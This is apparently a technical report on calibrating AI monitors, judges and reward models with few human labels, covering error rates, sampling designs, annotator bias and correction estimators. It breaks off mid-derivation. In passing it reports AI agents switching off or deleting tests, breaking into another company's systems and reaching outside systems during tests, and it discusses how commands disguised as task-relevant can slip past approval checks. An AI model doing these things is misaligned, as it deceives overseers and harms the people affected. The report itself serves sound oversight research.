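# Calibrating AI monitors, reward models and judges with few and possibly biased human labels

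## What is calibrated, and against what

Companies that build AI systems use other AI models to watch, grade and train them. A *monitor* is a model that reads another AI system's actions or outputs and flags or scores those that look harmful or against instructions. A *judge* is a language model that grades outputs or picks the better of two. A *reward model* learns from people's preferences to score outputs, and the AI system is then trained to produce outputs that score higher. *Scorer* means any of the three where the difference does not matter.

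Scorers make systematic errors, so developers calibrate them. They collect human verdicts on a small set of items (the *calibration set*), compare the scorer's output with those verdicts, and adjust the scorer or its output. Human verdicts are expensive, so there are never many of them, and people make systematic errors too.

### One case of each

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes a monitor in use on its staff's software work with Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands. For more than 90% of employees, a second model read at least 10% of the agent's edits and commands, along with the steps that led up to them, and looked for actions that departed from what the user wanted. It flagged on the order of 10,000 cases a week. Another model removed the common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts,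 which record what an agent read, wrote and did during a task.

Judges are mostly used to test models. A model answers a set of questions, a judge marks each answer correct or incorrect, and the developer reports the share marked correct as the model's accuracy. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this common practice statistically problematic and give the example of a judge that marks 30% of wrong answers correct and 10% of right answers incorrect.

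Less is public about reward models. In the same *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists internal models that generate preference scores for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn a high numerical reward. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists providing this reward among the tasks that leading AI companies are close to handing over entirely to AI. Training builds a reward model's errors into the next model, whereas the same errors in a judge would distort a report about a model.

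### Why human labels are scarce

A person labeling a transcript may have to decide whether an agent that switched off a test was fixing a nuisance or hiding a failure. This requires someone who knows the code, and such people have limited time for labeling. Anthropic wrote that its trust in the models that score its alignment audits rested mainly on "dozens of hours" of human review, which is not much for models that a safety assessment relies on in several places.

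The material is also long and plentiful. By August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), and its after-the-fact monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from such figures that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less, and that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents is escalated for review. Outside investigators face the same problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They had so much to read that they passed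 a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These problems are worse when positive cases are rare. After some of its models reached real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search recovered the four incidents the company already knew about. Even if each incident had filled a hundred transcripts, a person reading transcripts at random would have needed to read more than a million, on average, to find one. A random sample of a few hundred labeled transcripts would almost certainly contain no positive cases.

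### Three tasks with one name

The word "calibration" refers to at least three different jobs, and a scorer can be fit for one of them and useless for another.

*Correcting a measured rate* means using the scorer's count to estimate a true share across a whole population, such as the share of last month's transcripts that contain misbehaviour or the share of a model's answers that are right. It is enough to know how often each kind of error occurs, without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

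*Making a score mean a probability or a severity* concerns individual items. About 70% of the transcripts that a monitor scores at 0.7 should contain misbehaviour. If the monitor grades severity from 1 to 10, an 8 should match what an expert would call an 8. Anyone deciding which transcripts to send to a reviewer, or which actions to block, needs such scores. But calibration alone is not enough. If 10% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, a monitor that scored every transcript 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose which ones to read.

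*Making a training reward track what people want* depends on scoring outputs that the model has not yet produced. Training moves a model towards whatever scores highest, so a reward model has to rank outputs correctly even among the unusual ones that appear late in training. The absolute level of the score hardly matters, because adding ten points to every score does not change the order of any two answers, although the scores could then no longer be read as probabilities. A reward model can be right on average over ordinary answers and badly wrong about the few it rates highest, which are the answers that training reinforces.

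### Labels and errors

A *reference label* is the human or expert verdict used to check a scorer, whether or not that verdict is right. The *true label* is the verdict that the reference label is meant to capture, and it may never be observed. Much of the literature treats the two as the same. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and treat the result as the truth. This does no harm in their example of a sum (4 + 7), but it is more of a problem when the question is whether an agent meant to deceive.

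Sometimes the true label has no settled definition. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a model search those chats for harmful biological content, and that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teamers, who were deliberately testing the safeguards. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Many of the 1,197 flags may well have been right if the true label is "contains dangerous biology", but if it is "somebody was trying to do harm", there may have been no true positives, on the company's own reading.

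Errors in labels are either noise or bias. *Noise* averages out over many labels. If one of ten reviewers misreads a transcript, the other nine outvote the mistake. *Bias* pushes labels in one direction and does not average out. Anthropic describes a likely example. Claude Code asks the user to approve many of its commands, and this check appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic attributes this to users becoming less careful because nearly all such reviews find nothing malicious. Adding a second user with the same habits would not help, because they would miss the same commands.

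Agreement between a scorer and people is weak evidence that the scorer is accurate if both tend to miss the same cases. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes this point about OpenAI, which reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees catch only the obvious cases, a monitor that catches only those cases gets a perfect score.

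Four quantities describe how a rater or scorer errs when the verdict is yes or no. An item is *positive* if it has the property in question, which is misbehaviour for a monitor and usually correctness for a judge.

- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that the rater or scorer marks positive.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it marks negative.
- *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It equals the gap between the rate of positive marks among true positives and the rate among true negatives. At zero the verdict carries no information.
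- The *base rate* is the true share of positive items in the population.

A monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, so high sensitivity alone is weak evidence that a monitor works well.

### The running example

Take 10,000 agent transcripts, of which 10% contain misbehaviour. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 reads all of them. Its J is 0.70. On average the result looks like this:

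| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No misbehaviour | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| All transcripts | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

The monitor flags 0.08 + 0.09 = 17% of the transcripts when the true rate is 10%, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. The 10% base rate keeps the arithmetic easy, but it is far higher than any in the searches described above.

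The same reasoning gives a general formula. Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the *raw rate*, the share of items that the scorer marks positive. A share π of the items are truly positive, and the scorer marks a fraction Se of them. The remaining 1 − π are truly negative, and it wrongly marks a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Hence

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

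and, after collecting the terms in π,

p = (1 − Sp) + J × π.

Lee and colleagues derive the same expression for judges. Its second form is a straight line. In the example, the line rises from 0.10, the share of transcripts the monitor would flag if no agent ever misbehaved, to 0.80, the share it would flag if every transcript contained misbehaviour. The slope is J, here 0.70, so when the true rate of misbehaviour rises by ten percentage points, the flagged share rises by seven.

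Raw rates overstate rare events and understate common ones because the two kinds of error draw on different pools. False alarms come out of the negative items and misses come out of the positive ones. When misbehaviour is rare, the negative pool is so large that a small error rate yields more false alarms than there are cases to miss. With a base rate of 1% the monitor in the example still flags 10.7% of transcripts. When misbehaviour is common the balance tips the other way, and at a base rate of 60% the monitor flags only 52%. The errors cancel where

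π = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)),

which for this monitor is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. Below that point the raw rate is too high and above it too low.

Lee and colleagues' judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its reported accuracy matches the true accuracy only at 75%. A model that is right half the time gets a reported accuracy of 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. Similar distortion occurs even when a scorer doesn't lean towards one verdict. If a scorer gets a random 5% of all items wrong, positive and negative alike, a true base rate of 10% is measured as 14%.

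The formula also puts limits on real systems. Anthropic screens each action of its internal agents before it runs, and *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reported that about one in 47,000 was blocked in August. Unless the screen is worse than chance, its block rate cannot be lower than its false-alarm rate, so its specificity on those actions must have been at least 0.99998. Its sensitivity cannot be inferred from this figure, because a screen that missed nearly every harmful action could have the same block rate. Anthropic tested the Claude Code monitor on 187 synthetic transcripts of subtle attacks and found a sensitivity of 91%, but gave no specificity with it, and without one nobody can convert 10,000 flags a week into a rate of misbehaviour. The 91% also applies to real misbehaviour only to the extent that it resembles those synthetic attacks.

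### Two numbers

Suppose that human reviewers judge the same transcripts, or a random sample large enough to make sampling error negligible. They are cautious about accusing an agent and miss the subtler cases, so their sensitivity is 0.70 and their specificity is 0.98. They mark 8.8% of the transcripts as misbehaviour, of which 7 percentage points are correct and 1.8 are false positives. The monitor's figure is 17%. Someone who saw only the 8.8% and the 17% could not tell which was closer to the true rate.

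Most people would go with the reviewers, and in this example they come closer to the true 10%. But that depends on the base rate, as the formula makes plain when applied to both:

| True base rate | Monitor reports | Reviewers report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| 60% | 52.0% | 42.8% |

When the base rate is above about 19%, the monitor's figure is closer to the truth, even though neither party has changed. Choosing between the two figures on this basis requires already knowing the approximate base rate, which is what both were supposed to measure.

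If the error rates were known, one could solve the formula for the base rate. But in practice developers estimate a monitor's error rates by comparing it with reviewers, whose own error rates are seldom recorded. The two reported percentages are consistent with many combinations of base rate and error rates. They fit the example's base rate of 10%, but they would be the same if the base rate were 20%, the reviewers caught only 44% of the misbehaviour and never raised a false alarm, and the monitor had a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95.

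## Collecting a small set of human labels

Some labeling errors are specific to individual reviewers. Others come from how the developer collected the labels: which question the reviewers answered, which transcripts they saw, and what they knew when they answered.

### What to ask, and whom

A rater can give an absolute verdict ("does this transcript contain misbehaviour?"), score an output against a rubric (a list of criteria), or compare two outputs and pick the better one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters assessed outputs of deliberately varied quality. They took a median of 4.73 minutes to fill in an expert-written rubric and 1.92 minutes to make a comparison, yet the comparisons recovered the intended differences in quality better. Raters picked the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, and leaving out any single rater barely changed that figure. However, about 66% of this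 advantage over chance was associated with length. Raters may have been biased towards long answers, or the better answers may have needed more words.

Comparisons suit judges and reward models, which often have to rank outputs. But comparisons can't measure how often transcripts are harmful, because the worse of two may still be harmless. To calibrate the monitor in the running example, reviewers therefore need to answer a yes-or-no question about each transcript. The wording matters because a reviewer can often tell from a transcript whether an agent switched off a test without permission, but seldom whether it meant to deceive.

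The choice of raters also determines what a label means. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes the rater population an explicit part of its model of ratings. That population might be all the users in a region, one demographic group, or licensed radiologists. To learn whether users find an answer offensive, a developer needs ratings from users rather than from its own engineers, however careful they are. Judging whether a code change opened a security hole takes expertise that most users lack.

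### Which items to label

Reviewers usually start with flagged items because they are most likely to find something there. In the running example, they would read 1,700 transcripts and, if they judged every one correctly, confirm 800. The monitor's *precision*, the share of its flags that are right, is 47%. They would learn nothing about the 200 misses among the 8,300 unflagged transcripts. The same 800 correct flags and 900 false alarms could come from a monitor that missed nothing or from one that missed 2,000 cases and had a sensitivity of 29%.

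*To Err Is Human* (2025) addressed this gap in a test of an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers examined all 316 passages the checker flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate how many it missed, they inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the checker found 60% of them. If the inserted mistakes were typical, the 60 papers contained about 440 mistakes in total.

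Without such planted cases, reviewers have to read unflagged transcripts. Suppose they label a random 400 of the 8,300. On average they find about ten misses, or 2.4%. By the usual normal approximation, the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 3.9%, which is between 75 and 325 misses among all 8,300. Sensitivity is 800 divided by the sum of 800 and the number of misses, so it lies between 0.71 and 0.91. Four hundred expert labels are therefore too few to distinguish a monitor that misses more than a quarter of the misbehaviour from one that misses less than a tenth.

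A developer who can label only 400 of the 10,000 transcripts can choose them in several ways. *Simple random sampling* gives every transcript the same chance of being chosen. *Stratified sampling* sorts the transcripts into groups (strata) and fixes in advance how many to draw from each. The estimate of the base rate is most precise when each stratum's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. That product is about 1,700 × 0.50 for flagged transcripts and 8,300 × 0.15 for unflagged ones, so 160 labels go to the flagged transcripts and 240 to the unflagged. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from 800 labels drawn by simple random sampling.

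| How 400 labels fall | Flagged | Unflagged | 95% margin on base rate | 95% margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 68 | about 332 | ±2.9 points | ±12 points |
| Stratified, best for base rate | 160 | 240 | ±2.1 points | ±13 points |
| Stratified, best for sensitivity | 57 | 343 | ±2.6 points | ±12 points |

These margins cover only sampling error and are valid only if every label is correct. Stratifying improves the estimate of the base rate but does almost nothing for sensitivity, because misses are still rare among the many unflagged transcripts. Finer strata can help if the monitor gives scores and its misses tend to score high. Suppose that 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts fall just below the threshold and contain 150 of the 200 misses. If about 150 of the 400 labels for unflagged transcripts went to that group, the interval for sensitivity would narrow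 from 0.71–0.91 to roughly 0.73–0.88.

Strata can also be defined by subject matter. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine stratified human labels with a judge's verdicts on a larger set. They point out that a judge may be reliable on the capital of France and poor on the best way to cook a hamburger. Their method requires each stratum's share of the population, which is easy to find by sorting many unlabeled items. The ideal split of labels across strata is harder to find because it depends on the rates and variances that the labels are meant to measure, so developers have to approximate it, for instance from a small pilot sample.

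*Uncertainty-driven sampling* gives each item a chance of selection that rises with the scorer's uncertainty about it. This is efficient when the scorer is uncertain about the items it gets wrong. It works badly for a monitor that is confidently wrong about subtle attacks, because those transcripts are rarely selected for review. If one with a 1% chance of selection is drawn, it counts as 100 transcripts and shifts the estimate sharply. Fixed strata are cruder, but they avoid such extreme weights and let the developer know the number of labels in advance.

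With either method, the developer must record each item's probability of selection. In the earlier example of 160 flagged and 240 unflagged transcripts, the reviewers find on average 75 cases of misbehaviour in the flagged group and 6 in the unflagged group. Someone who received the 400 labels without these probabilities would calculate a base rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 93%, when the true figures are 10% and 80%. Weighting corrects this by counting each flagged label as 1,700/160, or about 11, transcripts and each unflagged label as 8,300/240, or about 35. The weights can't be reconstructed later if reviewers simply chose whatever looked interesting, and weighting can't account for items that had no chance of selection.

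*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a labelling effort in which some citations had no chance of being selected. Assessors checked AI-written answers against their cited sources, and systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. The budget did not cover all of them, so the organisers had only the first citation judged and used the savings to cover more topics. That is a sensible trade, but the labels describe only first citations, and later ones could be better or worse.

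### Many items or many raters

A budget of 400 verdicts can buy one verdict on each of 400 items or four on each of 100. For estimating a rate, the first is usually better. With N items and K raters per item, the sampling variance of the average is

(V_item + V_rater / K) / N,

where V_item is the variance between items and V_rater the variance between raters looking at the same item. If the budget B = N × K is fixed, this equals (K × V_item + V_rater) / B, which is smallest when K is 1. The formula assumes that raters err independently on every item.

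The advice changes when the verdict on each item matters, such as when a developer chooses between scorers by comparing them with people item by item. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) used the intraclass correlation to measure how much preference ratings reflect the item rather than the rater. The correlation is 0 when ratings carry no information about the items and 1 when raters agree completely. For text, it was only 0.24 with a single rater. The study puts the minimum for moderate reliability at three or four raters. About nine raters raised the correlation to 0.74, with diminishing returns after that.

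*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when comparing two models on a fixed budget, collecting more ratings on fewer items, sometimes as many as 100 per item, could give more reproducible results. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits carrying over from item to item, the best number of raters per item in its simulations rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another, and the total budget needed also rose. No one could afford close to this many expert ratings of agent transcripts. Designs with few ratings per item are still usable, but *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for judges in which each annotator labels only a few items, needs more items when there are few ratings per item or the labels are binary.

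Extra raters reduce random errors but not errors that all the raters share. If three of the running example's reviewers, each with a sensitivity of 0.70, voted on every transcript and erred independently, the majority would catch 78% of the misbehaviour. If all three missed the same subtle cases, the majority would catch only 70%, the same as one reviewer, and the developer would need three times as many labels. To estimate a base rate, a reasonable compromise is to give most items to one rater each, spread the items over many raters, and have several people label a random subset so that the developer can measure how much they disagree.

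### Whether raters see the scorer's verdict

Asking reviewers to correct the model's answers may save work, but it can bias their labels toward those answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. They tagged quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York, with themes from a fixed list. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. The majority agreed with 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when annotators worked without seeing them, and with 81–87%, depending on the display, when they saw them first. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect.

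GPT-4 looked much better when judged against the assisted labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unassisted labels. The annotators also agreed more often, with all five endorsing 38% of the suggestions when these were already highlighted on screen, compared with 8% without help. A developer who used agreement as a quality check would have concluded that the labels had improved. The content of the labels also changed, with the theme "basing decisions on data" growing from 4 quotes to 19.

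The themes have no ground-truth labels, so the experiment cannot show which labels were right. It also used crowdworkers, and experts may be less easily influenced. But a calibration set whose labels were influenced by the scorer's outputs is of little use for checking that scorer.

Showing annotators a model's suggestions doesn't always save time. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, annotators took 54 seconds per quote alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although the longer times included an extra question about the suggestions' quality. But the nine participants in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) took at most half as long when they saw the model's labels and explanations, and reported much less exhaustion. That helps if the aim is to label a large archive, but the labels still aren't independent of the model.

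*WhoSaidIt* (2026) keeps some of the benefit by revealing the model's output only after the annotator has recorded a verdict. An expert then reviews the disagreements. This catches some human oversights, since the model did find correct labels that the annotators had missed, but it cannot catch errors that the model and the annotator share. In the running example, the monitor and reviewers would disagree on about 1,420 transcripts if their errors were unrelated. Even if the expert settled all of these correctly, 60 cases of misbehaviour that both had missed would remain. If the reviewers tended to miss the same cases as the monitor, up to 200 would remain. The expert should therefore also review a random sample of the agreements.

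### Whether to allow "tie" and "unclear"

Raters who must answer "yes" or "no" can't show that they find both answers reasonable. Suppose that 40% of reviewers think a transcript clearly shows misbehaviour, 20% think it clearly doesn't, and 40% find both readings reasonable. The share of yes votes can then be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on how the undecided reviewers vote. A judge that is just as uncertain as the reviewers, but picks the opposite answer when in doubt, will look inaccurate. Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting *response sets*, in which the rater ticks every reasonable option, or adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable. When they had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments, the judge chosen by the usual forced-choice validation performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for several right answers.

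An "unclear" option also has drawbacks. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) reports an FBI follow-up study in which 72 examiners reassessed 25 fingerprint comparisons each. They repeated about 90% of their definite verdicts (match or exclusion), but only 68% of their inconclusive ones. When their reason for an inconclusive verdict was "insufficient", they gave it again in only 21% of cases. So an "unclear" label depends partly on the item and partly on the examiner's mood or threshold that day. It should stay in the data as a separate answer, because if a developer drops the unclear transcripts, the calibration set loses its hardest cases and the monitor's measured accuracy will probably rise even though the monitor hasn't improved.

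### How raters go wrong

*Length and tone.* *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that human preference data had a consistent but modest tendency to favour longer answers, and a slight tendency to favour a positive, supportive tone. Presentation can also outweigh content. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with an AI's and a human's annotations when judging them sentence by sentence. But when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's, a gap the researchers attribute to style and structure. These effects concern warmth and polish, but a confident tone may well have a similar effect. That would be worse for calibration, because a model can sound equally sure when it is right and when it is wrong.

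Experts miss many subtle faults even when checking is their whole task. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts verify the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a Youden's J of 0.34. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI had marked something that was absent and 40% of those where it had overlooked something. Doubting a rating did not always lead to a revision, and the experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% where it was right.

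Tired annotators may start repeating the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) counted how many identical labels came in a row. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. For two of the three annotators, long runs became more common in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three annotators is a small sample. Runs also lengthen when similar items appear together, so the items should be in random order.

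*Anchoring*, the pull of an answer that the rater has already seen, accounts for the results of Schroeder and colleagues.

### Working conditions and the rater-state audit

Circumstances such as fatigue could change what a rater prefers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for a broader version of this problem in data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It defines a *rater state shift* as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition during the work, caused for example by reading distressing material. The shift becomes a *confound* when it alters the recorded label.

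If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a shifted state, and the shift raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, that is three percentage points, and hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce it. Shared conditions also make raters' labels more alike, so they provide less information than the same number of independent labels. For groups of n raters whose labels have an intraclass correlation of ρ, the *design effect* is 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, and dividing the number of raters by it gives the equivalent number of independent raters. With groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

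Their hypothesis is that strained raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation and are slow to move on to advice. They derive five predictions:

- A rater's preference for such answers grows with exposure to distressing content.
- In models trained on such labels, the pattern is strong on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weak on neutral ones.
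- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models validate much more than they redirect.
- On borderline safety prompts, affected models lean towards support over refusal.

The first prediction requires records of individual raters, which only the companies hold.

The audit gives each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety, and collects at least five answers to each. Software then measures features such as the density of validating phrases and the ratio of validation to redirection. A planned pilot would test these measures rather than the hypothesis. It would compare three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, and drop any measure that fails a reliability threshold. GPT-4o, not people, rated the answers newly generated for that model's preference training, so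 any pattern found there could not be traced directly to tired raters.

The framework has no findings about raters so far. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the effect of strain on preference labels is a conjecture. But the framework is still useful for deciding what to record, which is who gave each label, when, in what order and after what other material. A stable mix of labels over time, after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, would be evidence against the conjecture.

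### Assessing and paying annotators

Checking an annotator against an expert works well when items have clear answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why it works poorly for preferences. In their model, an annotator pays attention to some items and guesses at random on the rest. When paying attention, the annotator chooses each answer as often as the population prefers it. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% the other, an expert drawn from the same population agrees with a fully attentive annotator 52% of the time and with one who guesses on a fifth of the items 51.6% of the time, which makes the two annotators almost impossible to tell apart. On three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 inspected items per annotator. A company that could afford this might as well have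 the experts label the data, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

One proposal is to give annotators some items twice, since an attentive person should usually make the same choice again. If attentive annotators contradict themselves on 5% of items, a fully attentive annotator repeats 95% of choices and one who guesses on a fifth of items repeats 86%. This gap does not shrink when people disagree with each other about which choice is better. However, the method measures care rather than accuracy, so a rater who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score. Repeated items can therefore supplement expert checks on clear cases but cannot replace them. Annotators who remember their first answer will also look more attentive than they are.

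The same checks can also determine annotators' pay. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under either scheme, the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly. With proportional pay, this loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of checked items, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. With the threshold bonus, the same increase cuts it only to a little under half. Both schemes reward whatever the check measures, so if it measures agreement with the scorer's verdict, annotators have a financial reason to copy that verdict.

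### Error or disagreement

When two reviewers disagree, one of them may have misread the transcript, or they may hold different views of what counts as misbehaviour. Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in ratings: lapses of attention, real differences in how people interpret the task, and arbitrary choices between reasonable answers when a form allows only one. Only the differences in interpretation provide information about the item. Their model assumes that all raters have lapses at the same rate, and it treats any answer a careful rater would consistently endorse as reflecting a real difference in interpretation. It would therefore treat a stable bias, such as a preference for long answers, as a legitimate point of view.

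Statistics alone cannot settle whether reviewers disagree because one of them made an error or because they hold different values, but it is often possible to ask them. Suppose an agent deleted a test that kept failing at random, and one reviewer calls this misbehaviour while another calls it housekeeping. If the second reviewer changes the verdict after being shown an earlier instruction never to delete tests, the original verdict was an error. If both have read the instruction and still disagree about whether breaking it to remove a useless test is serious, they disagree about values, and somebody has to decide what the rule is because collecting more labels will not produce the right answer.

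Majority voting makes that decision implicitly, by setting the cutoff at half. If four reviewers in ten call the deletion misbehaviour, a majority rule records a negative, but a rule that counts anything above 30% records a positive. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy choice. A developer can revise the cutoff only if it has kept each verdict with a code for the rater. Those records also allow it to calibrate a reward model to each rater separately.

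## Correcting a measured rate with human labels

The monitor in the running example flags 17% of transcripts, but only 10% contain misbehaviour. Reviewers have labeled a random 400 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the other 9,600 have only the monitor's verdict. We assume for now that the reviewers' labels are correct. Several methods can use these labels to correct the 17% figure. They differ in how heavily they rely on the monitor, and the method that gives the most precise estimate this month can be the worst one to reuse next month.

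One option is to ignore the monitor and use only the human labels. On average the reviewers find misbehaviour in 40 of their 400 transcripts and estimate a base rate of 10%. The *standard error* of an estimate is its typical distance from the truth due to chance in sampling. With base rate π and m labels it is √(π(1 − π)/m), here √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A method that uses the monitor is worthwhile only if its error is smaller than this.

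### Undoing the error rates

The *Rogan–Gladen estimator* is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for the raw rate, p = (1 − Sp) + J × π, and solves it for the base rate:

π = (p − (1 − Sp)) / J.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the raw rate leaves J times the misbehaviour rate, so dividing by J gives the misbehaviour rate. In the example, this is (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.10.

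The developer has to estimate Sp and J from the labeled transcripts. About 40 of them contain misbehaviour (call this number m₁) and show how often the monitor catches it. The other 360 (m₀) show how often it raises a false alarm. An error of one point in the raw rate moves the result by 1/J points, an error of one point in the specificity moves it by (1 − π)/J, and an error of one point in the sensitivity moves it by π/J. Squaring these factors and multiplying each by the variance of its input gives the formula that Lee and colleagues use for judges, where n is the number of unlabeled items:

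Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J².

In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.000015, 0.000203 and 0.000040. Dividing their sum by 0.49 gives a variance of 0.000525 and a standard error of 0.023, which is larger than the standard error we would get by ignoring the monitor. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Dividing by J² roughly doubles the total, and if J were 0.2, it would multiply the total by 25.

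The formula is too optimistic when the labeled sample contains few positives. If the sample held four cases of misbehaviour and the monitor caught all four, the estimated sensitivity would be 1 and its term in the formula would be zero. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, which turns four out of four into five out of six. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result that the corrected rate can have a larger average squared error than the raw rate. The running example would come close to this with 40 labels instead of 400, because the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the bias that the correction removes.

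### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) does not estimate the two error rates separately. It measures how far the monitor's flagged share exceeds the reviewers' share on the labeled transcripts and subtracts this difference from the raw rate. Write y for the share of labeled transcripts that the reviewers mark as misbehaviour and c for the share of the same transcripts that the monitor flags. Then

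PPI estimate = p − (c − y).

On average this is 17% − (17% − 10%) = 10%. Each labeled transcript contributes +1 to the average error if it is a false alarm, −1 if it is a miss and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is the share of transcripts on which monitor and reviewers disagree, minus the square of the average error, so

Var = p(1 − p)/n + [ disagreement − (p − π)² ] / m.

The monitor and the reviewers disagree on 11% of transcripts (9% are false alarms and 2% are misses). The standard error is 0.017, which is smaller than with Rogan–Gladen but slightly larger than with the human labels alone.

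PPI++ adds a weight λ that determines how much the monitor counts:

PPI++ estimate = y + λ × (p − c).

This estimate starts with the reviewers' figure and adds λ times the difference between the monitor's flag rates on the unlabeled and labeled transcripts. If the monitor flags a larger share of the unlabeled transcripts, the labeled sample probably contained less misbehaviour than usual, so the estimate goes up. The two flag rates are equal on average, so any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate. Setting λ to 0 uses the human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives PPI.

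Rogan–Gladen belongs to the same family. On the labeled transcripts the estimated error rates reproduce the flagged share exactly, c = (1 − Sp) + J × y. Replacing 1 − Sp in the Rogan–Gladen formula by c − J × y gives

Rogan–Gladen estimate = y + (p − c) / J,

which is the PPI++ formula with λ = 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. One variance formula therefore covers all four methods:

Var(λ) = [ π(1 − π) − 2λJ × π(1 − π) + λ² × p(1 − p) ] / m + λ² × p(1 − p) / n.

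For fixed rates this is a parabola in λ, with its lowest point at

λ* = n/(n + m) × J × π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p)).

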